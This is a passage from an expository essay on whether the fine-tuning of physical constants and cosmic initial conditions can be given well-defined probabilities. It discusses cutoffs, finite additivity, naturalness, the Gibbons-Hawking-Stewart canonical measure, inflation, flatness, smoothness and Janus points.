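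They also argue that a probability of zero would make Bayes's theorem unusable. The theorem, which is the rule for revising our confidence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence, divides by the probability of the evidence, and we can't divide by zero. But that probability is an average over all the hypotheses we take seriously. If one of them, such as design, gives life-permitting values a positive probability while its rivals give them zero, the average is positive and the theorem makes that hypothesis certain. This happens whether the life-permitting range runs from 1 to 2 or from 10^-10 to 10^10. The division is well defined, but this result is a strong reason to distrust the zero.

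### Replies that make the range finite

The most natural reply is that our theories apply only within limits. Physicists usually assume that the masses of fundamental particles are below the Planck scale, an energy of about 10^28 electronvolts, where gravity and quantum mechanics can no longer be treated separately. The range of possible masses is then huge but finite.

This restores a probability, but its value depends heavily on the other choices. Suppose life required some particle to have a mass between 1 and 2 times 10^11 electronvolts, roughly where the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lies. If the weight is spread evenly over the mass up to the Planck scale, the probability is about 10^-17. If it is spread evenly over the logarithm of the mass, from one electronvolt to the Planck scale, the probability is about 1%. Hincks doubts that the Planck scale is the right place to stop,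 or that all the values below it are equally probable. Our theories become unreliable at that scale, but it is a further assumption that the constants could not have been larger.

Barnes defends the finite range as part of a deliberately limited question. He thinks we can't ask what kind of universe to expect out of all the possible ones, because we would have to spread probability over every mathematical law, including laws nobody has thought of. So he asks only about universes that share our laws and differ in the 31 constants. He calls the hypothesis that nothing exists beyond the physical world "non-informative" about these constants, meaning that it gives us no reason to expect one value over another. He compares it to the theory that Alice shuffled a deck of cards thoroughly, which may well be true but doesn't help us predict the order of the cards. He then uses the distributions that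 physicists already assign to unknown constants when they test theories. One is a flat spread, which physicists have used for the cosmological constant.

This is the best argument for even spreading, because a theory with a free constant makes no definite predictions until someone says which values of the constant are likely. But Barnes acknowledges that nobody knows whether any general principle governs non-informative distributions over infinite sets, and the flat distribution is only one of several candidates. More importantly, no data can correct the initial spread in the life-permitting ratio, so a change in the spread changes the result by the same factor. When physicists estimate a constant from good data, by contrast, the data soon outweigh whatever spread they began with.

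Colyvan and colleagues consider a stronger version, in which the laws of physics set both the range and the distribution over it. They regard this as the most promising form of the argument, but they doubt that we can separate the laws from the values of their constants. They also say that if the distribution made life-permitting values very improbable, our existence would be a reason to doubt the distribution. This objection is fair while the distribution is uncertain. It would be weaker if physicists had derived the distribution from a well-tested theory, because we can always invent another distribution that peaks at the observed value.

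### Comparing only nearby values

The philosopher John Leslie uses an analogy to avoid the question of the whole range. Suppose a bullet hits a fly on a wall, with a large empty area around it. Leslie thinks this suggests that a marksman fired it, even if distant parts of the wall are so thick with flies that any bullet there would hit one, because only the local area matters. In the same way, life-permitting values might be rare among the values near ours, whatever is true farther away.

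Colyvan and colleagues reply that someone has to say how large the local area is. In the example with x, the ratio is 83% if the area runs from 0.9 to 2.1, 10% if it runs from 0 to 10, and 1% if it runs from 0 to 100.

The analogy also relies on knowledge that we lack about constants. We have seen many stray shots, so we know that unaimed bullets scatter over areas much bigger than a fly. Without similar knowledge about constants, the local comparison supports only the conditional claim that if the constant had to fall in this region, and if every part of the region were equally likely, a life-permitting value would be improbable. This claim is coherent and avoids the problem with infinity. But we can't use it to say how probable our universe was without knowing how likely the constant was to fall in the region.

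### Giving up countable additivity

The proof that no even spread exists uses countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of separate sets add up to the probability of all the sets combined. Pruss proposes to keep additivity for finite lists only, which leaves the rest of probability theory, including Bayes's theorem, usable. An even spread over all the positive numbers then exists, giving every finite range probability 0 and the whole range probability 1.

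He argues that we have less reason to believe in countable additivity than it seems. If we pick a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random, each single number has probability zero, yet together they have probability 1. So probabilities don't add up over uncountably many sets, and he sees no intuition that supports the rule for countable lists but not for uncountable ones. Finite additivity is different, because people whose beliefs violate it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose them money.

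Pruss also describes a bomb certain to explode somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place favoured over another. He thinks we would have no reason to fear for the Earth. If we knew the bomb would go off within 10^100 miles of us, we would be very safe, and if we knew it would go off farther away, we would be completely safe. Since we should be calm either way, we should be calm without knowing which. A countably additive probability can't represent this attitude, but a finitely additive one can.

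A consequence is that coarse tuning becomes as impressive as fine-tuning, which Pruss accepts. He argues that if we would be surprised to find a constant between 8 and 20.2 when it could have been anything up to 1,000, we should be more surprised when it could have been anything at all, and that the same reasoning works for any finite range. He admits that few people would bet $10,000 to win $1 that an unknown constant is greater than 10^100,000, though his view makes this a good bet. He answers that if they refuse because the other constants are all smaller than that, they have given the finite range a positive probability, which removes the problem with infinity.

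Suppose we spread two unrelated constants evenly over all positive values. Whatever value the first has, the second is larger with probability 1, because only a finite range lies below the first. So someone who measures only the first should be certain that the second is larger, while someone who measures only the second should be certain that the first is larger. Each can know this before measuring anything, which makes it a strange certainty to act on.

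Infinitesimal probabilities don't solve the problem either. Pruss reports an argument by Timothy McGrew against giving each interval of length 1 a probability i that is greater than zero but less than every ordinary positive number. The total would be i + i + i and so on. Grouping the intervals in pairs makes it 2i + 2i + 2i and so on, which is twice as much. The total would then have to equal twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

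### Naturalness and the missing distribution

Physicists make a similar argument without mentioning life. They call a theory "natural" if its dimensionless numbers, those without units, are not far larger or smaller than 1. A number far from 1, or a near-perfect cancellation between two large numbers, seems to need an explanation.

The mass of the Higgs boson is the standard example in particle physics. Quantum effects contribute at least 13 orders of magnitude more than the measured mass, so another term must cancel nearly all of it. If each term could have had any value up to the Planck mass with roughly equal probability, such a close cancellation would be extremely unlikely. Many physicists therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to find new particles that would explain the cancellation, but so far it has found none.

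Hossenfelder (2018) argues in *Screams for Explanation* that these claims use probabilities without a probability distribution. Physicists usually assume, mostly without saying so, that the values are spread around zero with a width of about 1, and conclude that a typical number is about 1. But if we assumed a width of 10^-14, typical numbers would be about 10^-14, so the conclusion repeats the assumption. A physicist could object that a distribution containing a number as small as 10^-14 is itself fine-tuned. Hossenfelder replies that we would then have to ask how probable that distribution is, and so on without end, unless we just declare one distribution to be best.

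She adds that a distribution is unnecessary, because physicists need only the one value they measure. Switching to Bayesian methods doesn't help, since the distribution returns as a prior, the probabilities assigned before looking at the data.

Hossenfelder accepts fine-tuning arguments when we know the distribution. For example, we can say how unusual our solar system is because we have observed others. Her historical example of an argument made without a known distribution is the old objection to the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. Astronomers could not see the stars shift during the year, so if the Earth moved, the stars had to be extremely far away. Critics found this absurd because they assumed, without evidence, that distances to stars should resemble distances between planets.

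She excludes fine-tuning for life from her discussion because it "rests on an entirely different logic". That is true of claims about which values would permit life. But the claim that those values were improbable also requires a probability distribution, so her objection applies equally to it. Hincks uses her objection this way.

Two other papers from 2018 accept that a distribution is necessary but are more hopeful about finding one. *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism* agrees that naturalness arguments have little bearing on a theory's plausibility unless they specify a distribution over the theory's parameters. In answer to the charge of excess baggage, it suggests that choosing a single value already means choosing a distribution, with all its weight at that value. The question is then whether a different distribution would be more appropriate.

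*Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* distinguishes between an extreme sceptic, who thinks the probability of a fine-tuned cancellation is impossible to estimate, an extreme believer, who assumes a flat distribution, and a moderate. The moderate assumes only that the distribution is not radically different from flat over a region much larger than the fine-tuned one. A precise cancellation is then generally improbable, and the exact shape of the distribution matters little. This rough assumption is easier to defend than an exact one, but in the example of the particle mass it excludes a distribution that is even in the logarithm, which people usually consider uninformative. That distribution puts about 10^15 times as much weight on the life-permitting range as a flat one does.

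### Sensitivity instead of probability

Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, accepts the criticism of probabilities. He thinks we can still say something objective about fine-tuning if we treat it as sensitivity, meaning how much a measured quantity changes when we change one of the theory's inputs.

A common measure of this is Δ, the percentage change in the measured quantity for a 1% change in the input. If the quantity is proportional to the square of the input, Δ is 2. Profumo calculates Δ for the total amount of dark matter in many theories and finds values from 1 to several thousand. If Δ is 50 and observers know the amount of dark matter to within 1%, they can work out the input to within 0.02%. So a large Δ means that observers can learn a lot about the input from a measurement. In his view, it doesn't mean that the universe is improbable or contrived.

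The axion, a hypothetical light particle, illustrates the difference. In one account, the amount of dark matter depends on roughly the square of an angle set in the early universe. Δ is therefore about 2 whether the angle is about 1 or about 0.003. But if we spread probability evenly over all angles, the chance of one as small as 0.003 is about one in a thousand. Even spreading suits an angle unusually well because an angle's range is finite, but Profumo still regards it as a modelling choice.

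Δ also depends on the choice of variable. In one theory, the amount of dark matter depends on two particles of nearly the same mass. Δ is about 1.3 if the input is the fractional gap between their masses and about 48 if it is the heavier particle's mass. Profumo responds that the choice of variable can change Δ but not the theory's class, which is determined by whether the amount of dark matter depends on the input as a power, as an exponential, or more steeply still. He argues that this holds for any well-behaved change of variable, which he defines as a smooth, reversible change that multiplies Δ by a finite, nonzero factor near the observed value.

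This doesn't hold as stated. Suppose the amount of dark matter is proportional to e^(−x) and the observed amount requires x to be 48. With x as the input, Δ is 48 and the theory is in the exponential class. With u = e^(−x) as the input, the amount is proportional to u, so Δ is 1 and the theory is in the power class. The change of input multiplies Δ by 1/48, which is neither zero nor infinite. His reason for rejecting the mass gap as an input, that its logarithm diverges when the gap is zero, has a similar problem. The two values of Δ, 1.3 and 48, differ by a factor of about 37, and that factor would be infinite if the gap were exactly zero.

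Profumo's second test, which allows only the inputs that the theory specifies independently, would exclude u. He gives it less weight because a deeper theory might specify different inputs. But the classes seem to need this test, so they depend on a preferred choice of variables, as the life-permitting ratio does. Δ still needs no distribution, and once we agree on the inputs, we can calculate it from the theory alone. It can't replace the life-permitting ratio, because it assigns no sizes to sets of possible universes and so can't show that a kind of universe is rare.

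### Whether the constraints could be met at all

The discussion so far has assumed that some values of the constants permit life, and considered how large a share they make up. Burov and Tsvelik (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology*, ask why any such values exist. Life imposes many requirements, and the laws contain few constants to adjust. If we wrote down the same number of requirements at random, how likely is it that at least one choice of constants would satisfy them all?

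They use a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take R requirements on V adjustable numbers. Each requirement is an inequality such as 3a − 2b > 0, with coefficients chosen at random from a distribution that is symmetric about zero. The probability that some choice of the numbers satisfies every inequality is

P(R, V) = [C(R−1, 0) + C(R−1, 1) + … + C(R−1, V−1)] / 2^(R−1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula is easiest to see with one adjustable number. Each inequality then requires it to be either positive or negative, so all of them must happen to agree. With 100 inequalities the probability is 2/2^100, or about 10^-30. In general the probability is one half when there are twice as many requirements as adjustable numbers, and it drops quickly beyond that.

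A published diagram shows nine requirements on the masses of the two lightest quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. With nine requirements (R = 9) and two constants (V = 2), the formula gives 9/256, or about 3.5%. The requirements also involve four other constants, and if these can vary too, V is 6 and the probability rises to about 86%, so this example is inconclusive. For physics as a whole, about a dozen constants enter the known requirements, so the probability is one half at about 24 requirements. Burov and Tsvelik suspect that the number of requirements is much higher, but they admit that no accepted list exists and leave the counting to future work.

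Their main example is chemistry. With suitable units, the equation that governs electrons in light atoms contains almost no adjustable constants, so mathematics fixes the relative strengths, lengths and angles of chemical bonds. The one adjustable number is the ratio of the temperature to the bond energy. For hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, they count 28 kinds of bond and estimate that these must meet about 100 requirements for life. For this case, the formula gives 10^-30.

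One objection is that life could have used four other elements. There are millions of ways to choose four from about 100, but this raises the probability only to around 10^-24. Another is that evolution adapts to whatever chemistry is available, so many of the requirements are unnecessary. The reply is that evolution needs a rich chemistry to begin with, and that the number of requirements would have to fall by more than a factor of ten to change the conclusion. With ten requirements the formula gives 0.2%, and with five about 6%.

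The objection about evolution is more serious than they allow. The list of requirements comes from the chemistry that life on Earth uses. A different chemistry would probably not meet the same list, but it could still support life if it met another list that life could have used. Nobody knows how many such lists there are.

The proposal avoids the problem of infinite ranges because Cover's formula doesn't depend on how large the constants can be. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't affect the inequalities. But the proposal still spreads weight evenly, this time over possible laws, because a distribution symmetric about zero makes each requirement equally likely to point either way. This assumption produces almost all the improbability. If each of the 100 requirements independently had a 90% chance of pointing the same way, the probability would be about 3 in 100,000 instead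 of 10^-30.

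## The measure derived from Einstein's equations

Nobody has a theory that assigns weights to the constants of nature. Physicists have better prospects of weighting cosmic histories that share the same constants and differ in how space and matter behave, because they can write Einstein's equations in the same mathematical form as the equations for a gas in a box. Every system of that form has a natural way to measure the size of a set of states. In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart used this to construct a measure on histories of the universe, which cosmologists call the canonical measure or the Gibbons-Hawking-Stewart measure. It is attractive because the weights seem to follow from the laws of physics, so nobody has to choose them.

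### Phase space and Liouville's theorem

The phase space of a mechanical system is the set of all its possible states, where a state gives the position and momentum of every particle. Each state is a point in phase space, and a history is a curve. A particle moving along a line has one position and one momentum, so its phase space is a plane, and the natural size of a set of states is its area. With more particles, the size is a volume in more dimensions.

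By Liouville's theorem, a set of states keeps its size as the states evolve. If the states in a set A turn into the states in a set A′, then

Ω(A′) = Ω(A)

where Ω is the volume in phase space. Take all the states of a free particle of mass 1 whose position and velocity both lie between 0 and 1. This set is a square of area 1. Ten seconds later the positions range from 0 to 11, because the fastest particles have moved 10 units. But at any one velocity the positions still span a length of 1, so the square has become a long, slanted strip whose area is still 1. The set has stretched in one direction and thinned in another.

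The theorem challenges the idea that inflation explains why our universe is special. Cosmologists hoped that inflation would turn many kinds of early universe into smooth, flat ones, but a large set of states can't evolve into a small one. If universes like ours take up a tiny part of phase space now, the early states that lead to them took up an equally tiny part, whatever happened in between. Roger Penrose made the core of this argument before anyone had proposed inflation. He later drew a creator holding a pin over phase space, who has to hit a tiny region to produce our universe. By the entropy figures Carroll uses, that region is smaller than the whole of phase space by a factor of about e^(10^122). Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, conclude that inflation can at best move the set of suitable starting states from one part of phase space to another.

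This assumes that the universe had as many possible states when it was small as it has now. Some cosmologists deny this because no wave can be shorter than the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, so a small region has room for fewer kinds of waves. Carroll and Tam reply that every state of our expanding universe has a matching state of a contracting one. If the laws of physics are reversible, different contracting universes must end up in different small states, so there must be at least as many small states as large ones. Most of the small states would be extremely lumpy, and we have no theory that describes them. The argument is convincing if the laws of quantum gravity are reversible, which Carroll and Tam admit is an assumption.

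### Counting each history once

A general universe can vary from place to place in infinitely many ways, so most calculations start with universes that are the same everywhere and contain a single scalar field, whose value φ is the same throughout space at each moment. The field has potential energy and behaves like a ball rolling down a hill, with the expansion of space acting as friction. Four numbers then fix the state: φ, the scale factor a (which tracks the size of space), and the momentum that goes with each.

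Einstein's equations require the total energy, including gravity's, to be zero, so only some combinations of the four quantities are allowed. The allowed states form a three-dimensional surface, and the histories are curves that fill it. Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart measure the size of a set of histories by where they cross a slice that each history crosses once. Adding up all the states the histories pass through would count each history many times, because it supplies a different state at every moment. In flat universes of this kind, the expansion rate H never increases, so choosing a value H* picks out one state from each history.

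Gibbons and Turok compare the histories to magnetic field lines and the measure to the flux through a surface. Any surface that cuts the same lines has the same flux, so the choice of H* does not change the size of a given bundle of histories. In universes with positively curved space, H can rise for a while, and a history may then cross the surface three times. The measure counts crossings in the wrong direction as negative, so a history that runs from a big bang to a big crunch still counts once overall.

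Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart wanted a measure on histories to meet three conditions:

- It should be positive.
- It should depend only on the dynamics, and not on how anyone divides spacetime into moments or which variables they use.
- It should respect the symmetries of the set of solutions without any added ingredient, such as a cutoff at the Planck scale, that the equations don't contain.

The canonical measure meets all three conditions, and Carroll describes it as the only one that does. Because it doesn't depend on the choice of variables, it improves on spreading probability evenly over constants, where replacing K by e^(−K) changes the life-permitting ratio. The ban on added ingredients is harder to satisfy when calculating probabilities, because the total measure is infinite. Everyone who has derived a probability of inflation from it has had to add something.

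### How probable was inflation?

Schiffrin and Wald work through the simplest case, a flat universe of finite volume whose field has potential energy ½m²φ². In units where the Planck scale is 1, the expansion rate obeys

H² = (v² + m²φ²) / 6

where v is the speed at which φ changes. Inflation happens when the potential energy dominates, which means that v is small compared with mφ. The field then rolls slowly, H hardly changes, and space grows exponentially. A field that starts out moving fast soon loses its speed to the friction, before φ has changed much. What matters is therefore the value of φ early on, and the number of e-folds (each one a growth in length by a factor of 2.718) is roughly

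N ≈ φ² / 4

For 60 e-folds, φ has to start above about 15.5 or below about −15.5. The starting size of the universe makes no difference, because in a flat universe the value of the scale factor a doesn't affect how the field moves.

On the slice where H = H*, the canonical measure of a small region is proportional to

√(6H*² − m²φ²) × a² da dφ

The energy equation confines φ to a finite range, so the total measure is infinite only because a can be arbitrarily large. The obvious remedy is to keep only universes with a below some limit, but we must then choose the time at which to apply that limit.

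If we apply the measure early, while H is close to the Planck scale, it is a product of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on φ, so the a part cancels from the fraction. With Carroll and Tam's numbers, m is 3 × 10^-6, which fits the observed ripples in the cosmic microwave background, and φ can be anything up to about 470,000 in either direction. (Their paper prints m as 3 × 10^-3, which Schiffrin and Wald confirmed was a typing error.) Only values of φ between −15.5 and 15.5 give fewer than 60 e-folds of inflation. The measure is densest in the middle of the range and falls to zero at the edges. Allowing for this, the band contains about 4 histories in 100,000, so the probability of at least 60 e-folds is 0.99996.

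The limit can also be applied late, when inflation would just have ended. A universe that inflated by N e-folds is e^N times larger than it was before, so it stays under the limit only if it began e^N times smaller. Because the measure grows as the cube of a, the inflating histories that survive the limit count for only e^(−3N) as much as they did, and this factor outweighs everything else in the calculation. For N = 60, Schiffrin and Wald put the probability at around 10^-80. This agrees with Gibbons and Turok, whose more careful approximation also divides by the square root of N.

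A simplified case shows the reversal. Suppose that between two times, half of all histories expand tenfold in every direction and the other half stay the same size. If we count only universes up to size 1 at the earlier time, half of them will expand. If we apply that limit at the later time instead, the expanding universes must have started no larger than 0.1. They then count for a thousandth as much as the rest, so their share is 1 in 1,001.

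This dependence on when the limit is applied is consistent with Liouville's theorem, which guarantees that a set of histories has the same size whenever we measure it. "Universes smaller than the limit when H was near the Planck scale" and "universes smaller than the limit when inflation ended" are different sets of histories. If we followed the early set forward, its size wouldn't change and 0.99996 of it would still be inflating histories, but many of those universes would by then be far above the limit. As with the free particle's strip, the set keeps its size but changes its shape, so applying the same limit at different times gives different answers. Hawking and Don Page explained this in 1988, but according to Schiffrin and Wald the explanation was not widely known. The share of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which they are counted, and a cosmologist likewise has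 to choose an ordering that the measure doesn't contain.

Carroll and Tam suppose that some unknown process sets the initial conditions near the Planck scale, so they evaluate the measure then. Gibbons and Turok treat all universes as the same if their curvature is too small for anyone to detect, which amounts to a limit on the scale factor a. They see no reason to make this judgment at the Planck time instead of today. They add that the result would depend strongly on the exact value of an early limit, but in Schiffrin and Wald's exactly flat model the limit's value cancels out at both times. Neither choice of time follows from Einstein's equations, and Schiffrin and Wald decline to pick one.

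A common argument for inflation seems to avoid the choice. If we plot the value of the field against its speed, histories from all over the plot converge on the inflating path, so cosmologists often call inflation an "attractor". Assuming that histories are spread evenly over such a plot, Lev Kofman, Andrei Linde and Viatcheslav Mukhanov argued that all but about one in a million would inflate. Carroll and Tam reply that systems that obey Liouville's theorem can't have attractors. The plot appears to show one because it uses the field's speed rather than its momentum, which is the speed multiplied by a³. While the histories bunch together on the plot, they spread out in a. Gibbons and Turok get their tiny probability from the same bunching. When they trace a history backwards from the end of inflation, any departure from the ideal inflating path grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, with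 every e-fold. A history can have 60 e-folds behind it only if it ends within about e^(−180) of the ideal path.

The probability also depends on the shape of the potential. For a field whose potential energy follows a cosine curve, Carroll and Tam's early evaluation gives only 0.17.

All these figures are for perfectly uniform universes, which are a slice of zero size within the full collection. Proportions within a slice can differ from those in the whole, as when a road runs mostly through farmland in a county that is mostly forest. Schiffrin and Wald therefore include universes with small ripples. Evaluating the measure early then makes inflation even more probable than before, and evaluating it late makes inflation much less probable. If 𝒩 is the number of density waves included, with two gravitational waves for each, the late result for N e-folds falls to about e^(−(3+7𝒩)N). Even with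 one density wave, the probability of 60 e-folds is about 10^-260.

Including ripples also means choosing the shortest wavelength to include, and expansion keeps stretching the waves. If we leave out every wave shorter than the Planck length, the number of waves grows with time and Liouville's theorem no longer applies. If we follow a fixed set of waves instead, some of them were shorter than the Planck length early on, where nobody trusts the theory. We also have to decide what counts as a small ripple and at what time, because most universes that are nearly uniform today were very uneven in the past.

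### Flatness and smoothness

Carroll uses the same measure to ask whether two other features of our universe are special. One is that space is very nearly flat. As a universe of ordinary matter and radiation expands, curvature becomes more important relative to them. For curvature to be unimportant today, its ratio to matter and radiation must have been below about 10^-55 in the very early universe. Cosmologists call the need for such a small early ratio the flatness problem. Carroll points out that the ratio is surprising only if we expected all values to be equally likely, which nobody has justified.

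In the canonical measure, the density of universes near zero curvature goes as 1/|Ω_k|^(5/2), where Ω_k is the share of curvature in the equation for the expansion rate. Near zero, each time we lower a threshold on the curvature by a factor of 100, the measure of the universes above it grows a thousandfold, so the total grows without limit as the threshold approaches zero. The same thing happens in universes filled only with radiation, so inflation isn't the cause. Carroll and Tam conclude that almost all uniform universes are spatially flat and that the flatness problem doesn't exist.

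McCoy (2017), in *Can Typicality Arguments Dissolve Cosmology's Flatness Problem?*, argues that Carroll and Tam misinterpret the infinite measure. Flat, positively curved and negatively curved universes form three separate collections, and no universe can move from one to another. The measure of each collection is infinite because the scale factor a has no upper limit. Curvature is proportional to 1/a², so the concentration of slightly curved universes is the excess of large ones, expressed in terms of curvature. Curved universes therefore have infinite measure, as flat ones do, rather than the zero measure Carroll and Tam assign them, and the measure alone doesn't determine which kind is more typical.

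A weaker claim survives, which is that for any amount of curvature we pick, almost all curved universes have less than that when H reaches a given value. McCoy objects that, by this reasoning, any curvature astronomers measured in our universe would seem suspiciously large, however small it was, because almost all curved universes with the same expansion rate would be flatter. He concludes that there is no such thing as a typical uniform universe, and that we would need a well-motivated standard of "nearly flat" before we could ask whether our universe meets it.

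He is right about the claim that flatness is typical, but Carroll also makes a narrower point that doesn't depend on it. The usual flatness problem assumes, without justification, an even spread over Ω_k that the laws don't favour. This removes the argument that flatness was improbable, but it doesn't show that flatness was probable.

McCoy makes a similar objection to both attempts to get a finite answer. Gibbons and Turok remove the infinity by merging nearly flat universes because nobody could tell them apart. But nobody could tell apart two universes with nearly the same large curvature, and if Gibbons and Turok merged those too, no universes would be left to count. Carroll and Tam instead give all the curved universes zero weight. McCoy argues that neither result is still the canonical measure, so neither has whatever authority that measure had from being natural. Carroll now calls his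 2010 procedure with Tam faulty because its answer depended on the slice. He and Grant Remmen later constructed a measure for flat universes alone by requiring that it stay constant in time. Using this measure with the ½m²φ² potential, they expect a very large amount of inflation.

The result for smoothness, the other feature, is very different. A nearly uniform universe can be described as a uniform one with waves of many lengths running through it, each with an amplitude and a momentum. Carroll and Tam find that the canonical measure is completely even in these variables. It is not concentrated at small amplitudes, so it gives no reason to expect a smooth universe.

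They then estimate how rare smoothness is. The amplitudes have no upper limit, so the fraction of all universes that are smooth isn't well defined. They can still ask what fraction of the universes that were smooth to one part in 100,000 at a fairly late time were also smooth much earlier. The late time is when matter and radiation had equal densities, somewhat before the microwave background formed. The early time is when the temperature was about 10^16 billion electronvolts, a scale at which three of the four forces may merge. A wave counts as smooth then if its amplitude is below 1.

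The general solution for a long wave has one part that stays constant and another that dies away as the universe expands. Between the two times the dying part shrinks by a factor of about 10^76. A wave can therefore be tiny at the late time and still have been enormous at the early one, and for each wave only about one allowed combination in 10^66 was small at both times. Carroll and Tam count about a million waves, ranging from the size of the region that became our observable universe down to a hundredth of that. Since all of them have to be small, the fraction of histories that were smooth at the early time is

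(10^-66)^1,000,000 = 10^(−6.6 × 10^7)

or a decimal point followed by 66 million zeros. The exponent depends on how many waves we count, and Carroll and Tam left out all the shorter ones, so the true fraction is smaller. Unlike the probability of inflation, this result doesn't reverse when someone changes the procedure. Other late times give similarly tiny fractions.

It also narrows the disagreement over inflation. Inflation can't begin unless a region is already smooth, so Carroll and Tam take 10^(−6.6 × 10^7) as an upper limit on the fraction of realistic histories that inflated. They regard their own figure of 0.99996 as physically irrelevant because it comes from universes without the lumps that can prevent inflation. Both pairs therefore think inflating histories are extremely rare.

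Cosmologists usually describe the puzzle of smoothness as the horizon problem. Widely separated parts of the sky have the same temperature although, without inflation, no signal could have passed between them. Carroll thinks this emphasis is misplaced, because gravity would have made those regions lumpier if they had been in contact long enough to settle down together. In his view, cosmologists need to explain why the actual history belongs to such a small set of histories.

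None of this means that our universe probably had a lumpy beginning. Counting the histories that fit the present works for predictions, but in a world where entropy increases it gives false answers about the past, as it did for the half-spread gas that seemed to have just gathered itself together. Schiffrin and Wald therefore say that the rarity of inflation among histories that look like ours today is not evidence about whether inflation happened. We learn about the early universe by proposing something simple and checking its predictions. Physicists came to believe that the lightest elements formed in the first minutes in this way, not by running today's mixture of elements backwards.

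Carroll would agree, since he offers the fraction as a measure of how much a theory of the beginning has to explain. He and Tam think inflation could still make the beginning easier to explain. Without inflation, the region that became our observable universe was about a centimetre across when its density reached the Planck scale, and it had to be extremely smooth throughout. With inflation, it could have been about one Planck length across and would not have needed to be nearly as smooth. Such a starting point is even rarer in phase space, but it is small and easy to describe. The case for inflation then rests on simplicity, which the canonical measure doesn't take into account.

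### Why the measure suits a gas better than a universe

Cosmologists borrowed the measure from the physics of gases, where Schiffrin and Wald justify it by the motion of the gas. They insist that ignorance can't justify it, because we can't derive anything from ignorance. If a system eventually passes through all the states its energy allows, then for almost every starting state the fraction of time it spends in a region is proportional to the region's volume. Someone who looks at a random moment will therefore find it in a large region most of the time. Passing through all the states takes far longer than anyone could wait. But a gas's starting condition stops mattering much sooner, once its molecules have collided many times and drifted across the box, and then volume is a good guide to probability.

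They find three ways in which this can fail, and the universe shows all of them:

- The available phase space may be infinite, so that no system can explore a fair share of it. This is already true of the simplest uniform universes.
- The system may not have had time to settle. The largest waves in the universe take about as long to change as the universe has existed.
- The rules may keep changing as the system evolves. In an expanding universe the effective energy function for large-scale features depends on time, so the features go on depending on how they started.

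Gravity causes problems for the ordinary reasoning even on smaller scales. If point particles in a box attract one another by Newton's law, some of them form tighter and tighter clumps, and the energy this releases heats the rest. The process never ends, and no equilibrium exists. In general relativity black holes stop the process, but collecting the matter into them takes far longer than the present age of the universe. The ordinary reasoning still works for a box of gas or any other system that is small, isolated and not held together by its own gravity.

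Schiffrin and Wald say the only way left to justify the measure for the universe as a whole is to suppose that a "blindfolded creator" threw a dart at a board on which every region has its canonical size. They call this an unsupported hypothesis. The throw has to be random for the sizes of the regions to be probabilities, whereas Penrose imagined a creator taking aim, to show how special our universe is. Gibbons and Turok concede much of this. They say they have no argument that their measure is unique or even physically relevant, and the universes in their ensemble can't settle into equilibrium because they never interact. They recommend the measure as an unbiased starting point, by the principle of indifference, for judging how much a theory of the universe's beginning narrows the possibilities.

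That is a reasonable use of a measure, but it requires agreement on the starting point, which for inflation can be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1. The canonical measure works much better for smoothness, where the result doesn't depend on a disputed cutoff. A critic can still ask why histories should count in proportion to their canonical size. Carroll answers that the laws single out this measure and that we are only looking for clues. That is enough if we want clues, but it doesn't make the fractions probabilities.

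The philosopher of physics Sean Gryb argued in *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* (2021) that the measure has a fault that no justification could repair, because it counts universes that differ only in overall scale, and are therefore indistinguishable, more than once. In the flat model, counting them once means dropping the factor a² da. The total is then finite instead of infinite, and no cutoff is necessary. But the probability that the remaining part, which contains φ, gives for inflation depends on when we evaluate it, and is close to 1 early on and close to 0 at the end of inflation. The original measure was constant only because the spreading in a offset the bunching in φ, so removing the repeated counting makes the measure change with time.

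One can object that size isn't always redundant. Schiffrin and Wald's flat universe has a finite volume, so at a given expansion rate H it contains a definite number of regions as wide as the distance light travels in a time 1/H. Universes with different numbers of these regions are different, even if an observer who sees only one region can't tell which universe she is in. Gryb's argument is more persuasive when space is infinite, because a then describes only the size of the patch we chose to study.

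If the measure has to change with time, we must choose the time at which to apply it. For their toy universe of gravitating particles, Barbour and colleagues choose the moment when the system is smallest, which they call the Janus point after the Roman god who looks both ways. They agree that reasoning about entropy developed for confined systems shouldn't be applied to a universe, which has no walls. Particles that move freely through empty space always end up flying directly away from their common centre, at speeds proportional to their distances from it. Their positions and momenta are then tightly correlated, so we can't choose them independently. The same is true in the distant past, when the particles were flying towards the centre. Between these two periods there is exactly one Janus point. Barbour and colleagues showed that, under some restrictions, every history of their gravitating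 particles has one too.

The data at the Janus point are free of these correlations, so they say we should apply an unbiased measure there. Since size doesn't count, this measure has a finite total, and the toy universe avoids both the infinity and the choice between an early and a late time. Clusters form on both sides of the Janus point, so observers on either side would see time running away from it. With three particles, histories that are more probable by this measure behave differently from less probable ones, so observers could in principle find out whether their universe was typical.

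The proposal depends on every history having a Janus point, which Barbour and colleagues proved for Newtonian particles but not for Einstein's equations. They suggest that our Big Bang may be a Janus point, with a twin universe on the other side where time runs the opposite way. Without such a point, a cosmologist who treats size as redundant still has to choose when to evaluate the measure, and in the inflation model the answer depends on that choice.

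## Counting the universes that eternal inflation would produce

The canonical measure covers possible histories, only one of which need be real, so its fractions are not frequencies. If a physical process made many universes, we could define the probability of a kind of universe as the fraction of them that are of that kind. The process cosmologists usually have in mind is eternal inflation, but it would produce infinitely many universes, which makes that fraction hard to define.

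### How the process makes infinitely many of everything

A vacuum is a state that empty space can settle into, with its own energy density and its own values of the constants. Space in a vacuum with positive energy expands exponentially. If the vacuum is only metastable, small bubbles of a different vacuum appear in it by quantum tunnelling, the process that lets a helium nucleus escape from a uranium atom. The bubbles grow at nearly the speed of light, but the space between them grows too. If the old vacuum triples in volume at every tick of a clock and loses half of that volume to bubbles, it still grows by half at each tick, so it never stops making bubbles. String theory seems to allow a huge number of vacua, which physicists call the landscape, and bubbles can form inside bubbles. Every vacuum that this process can reach therefore occurs infinitely many times.

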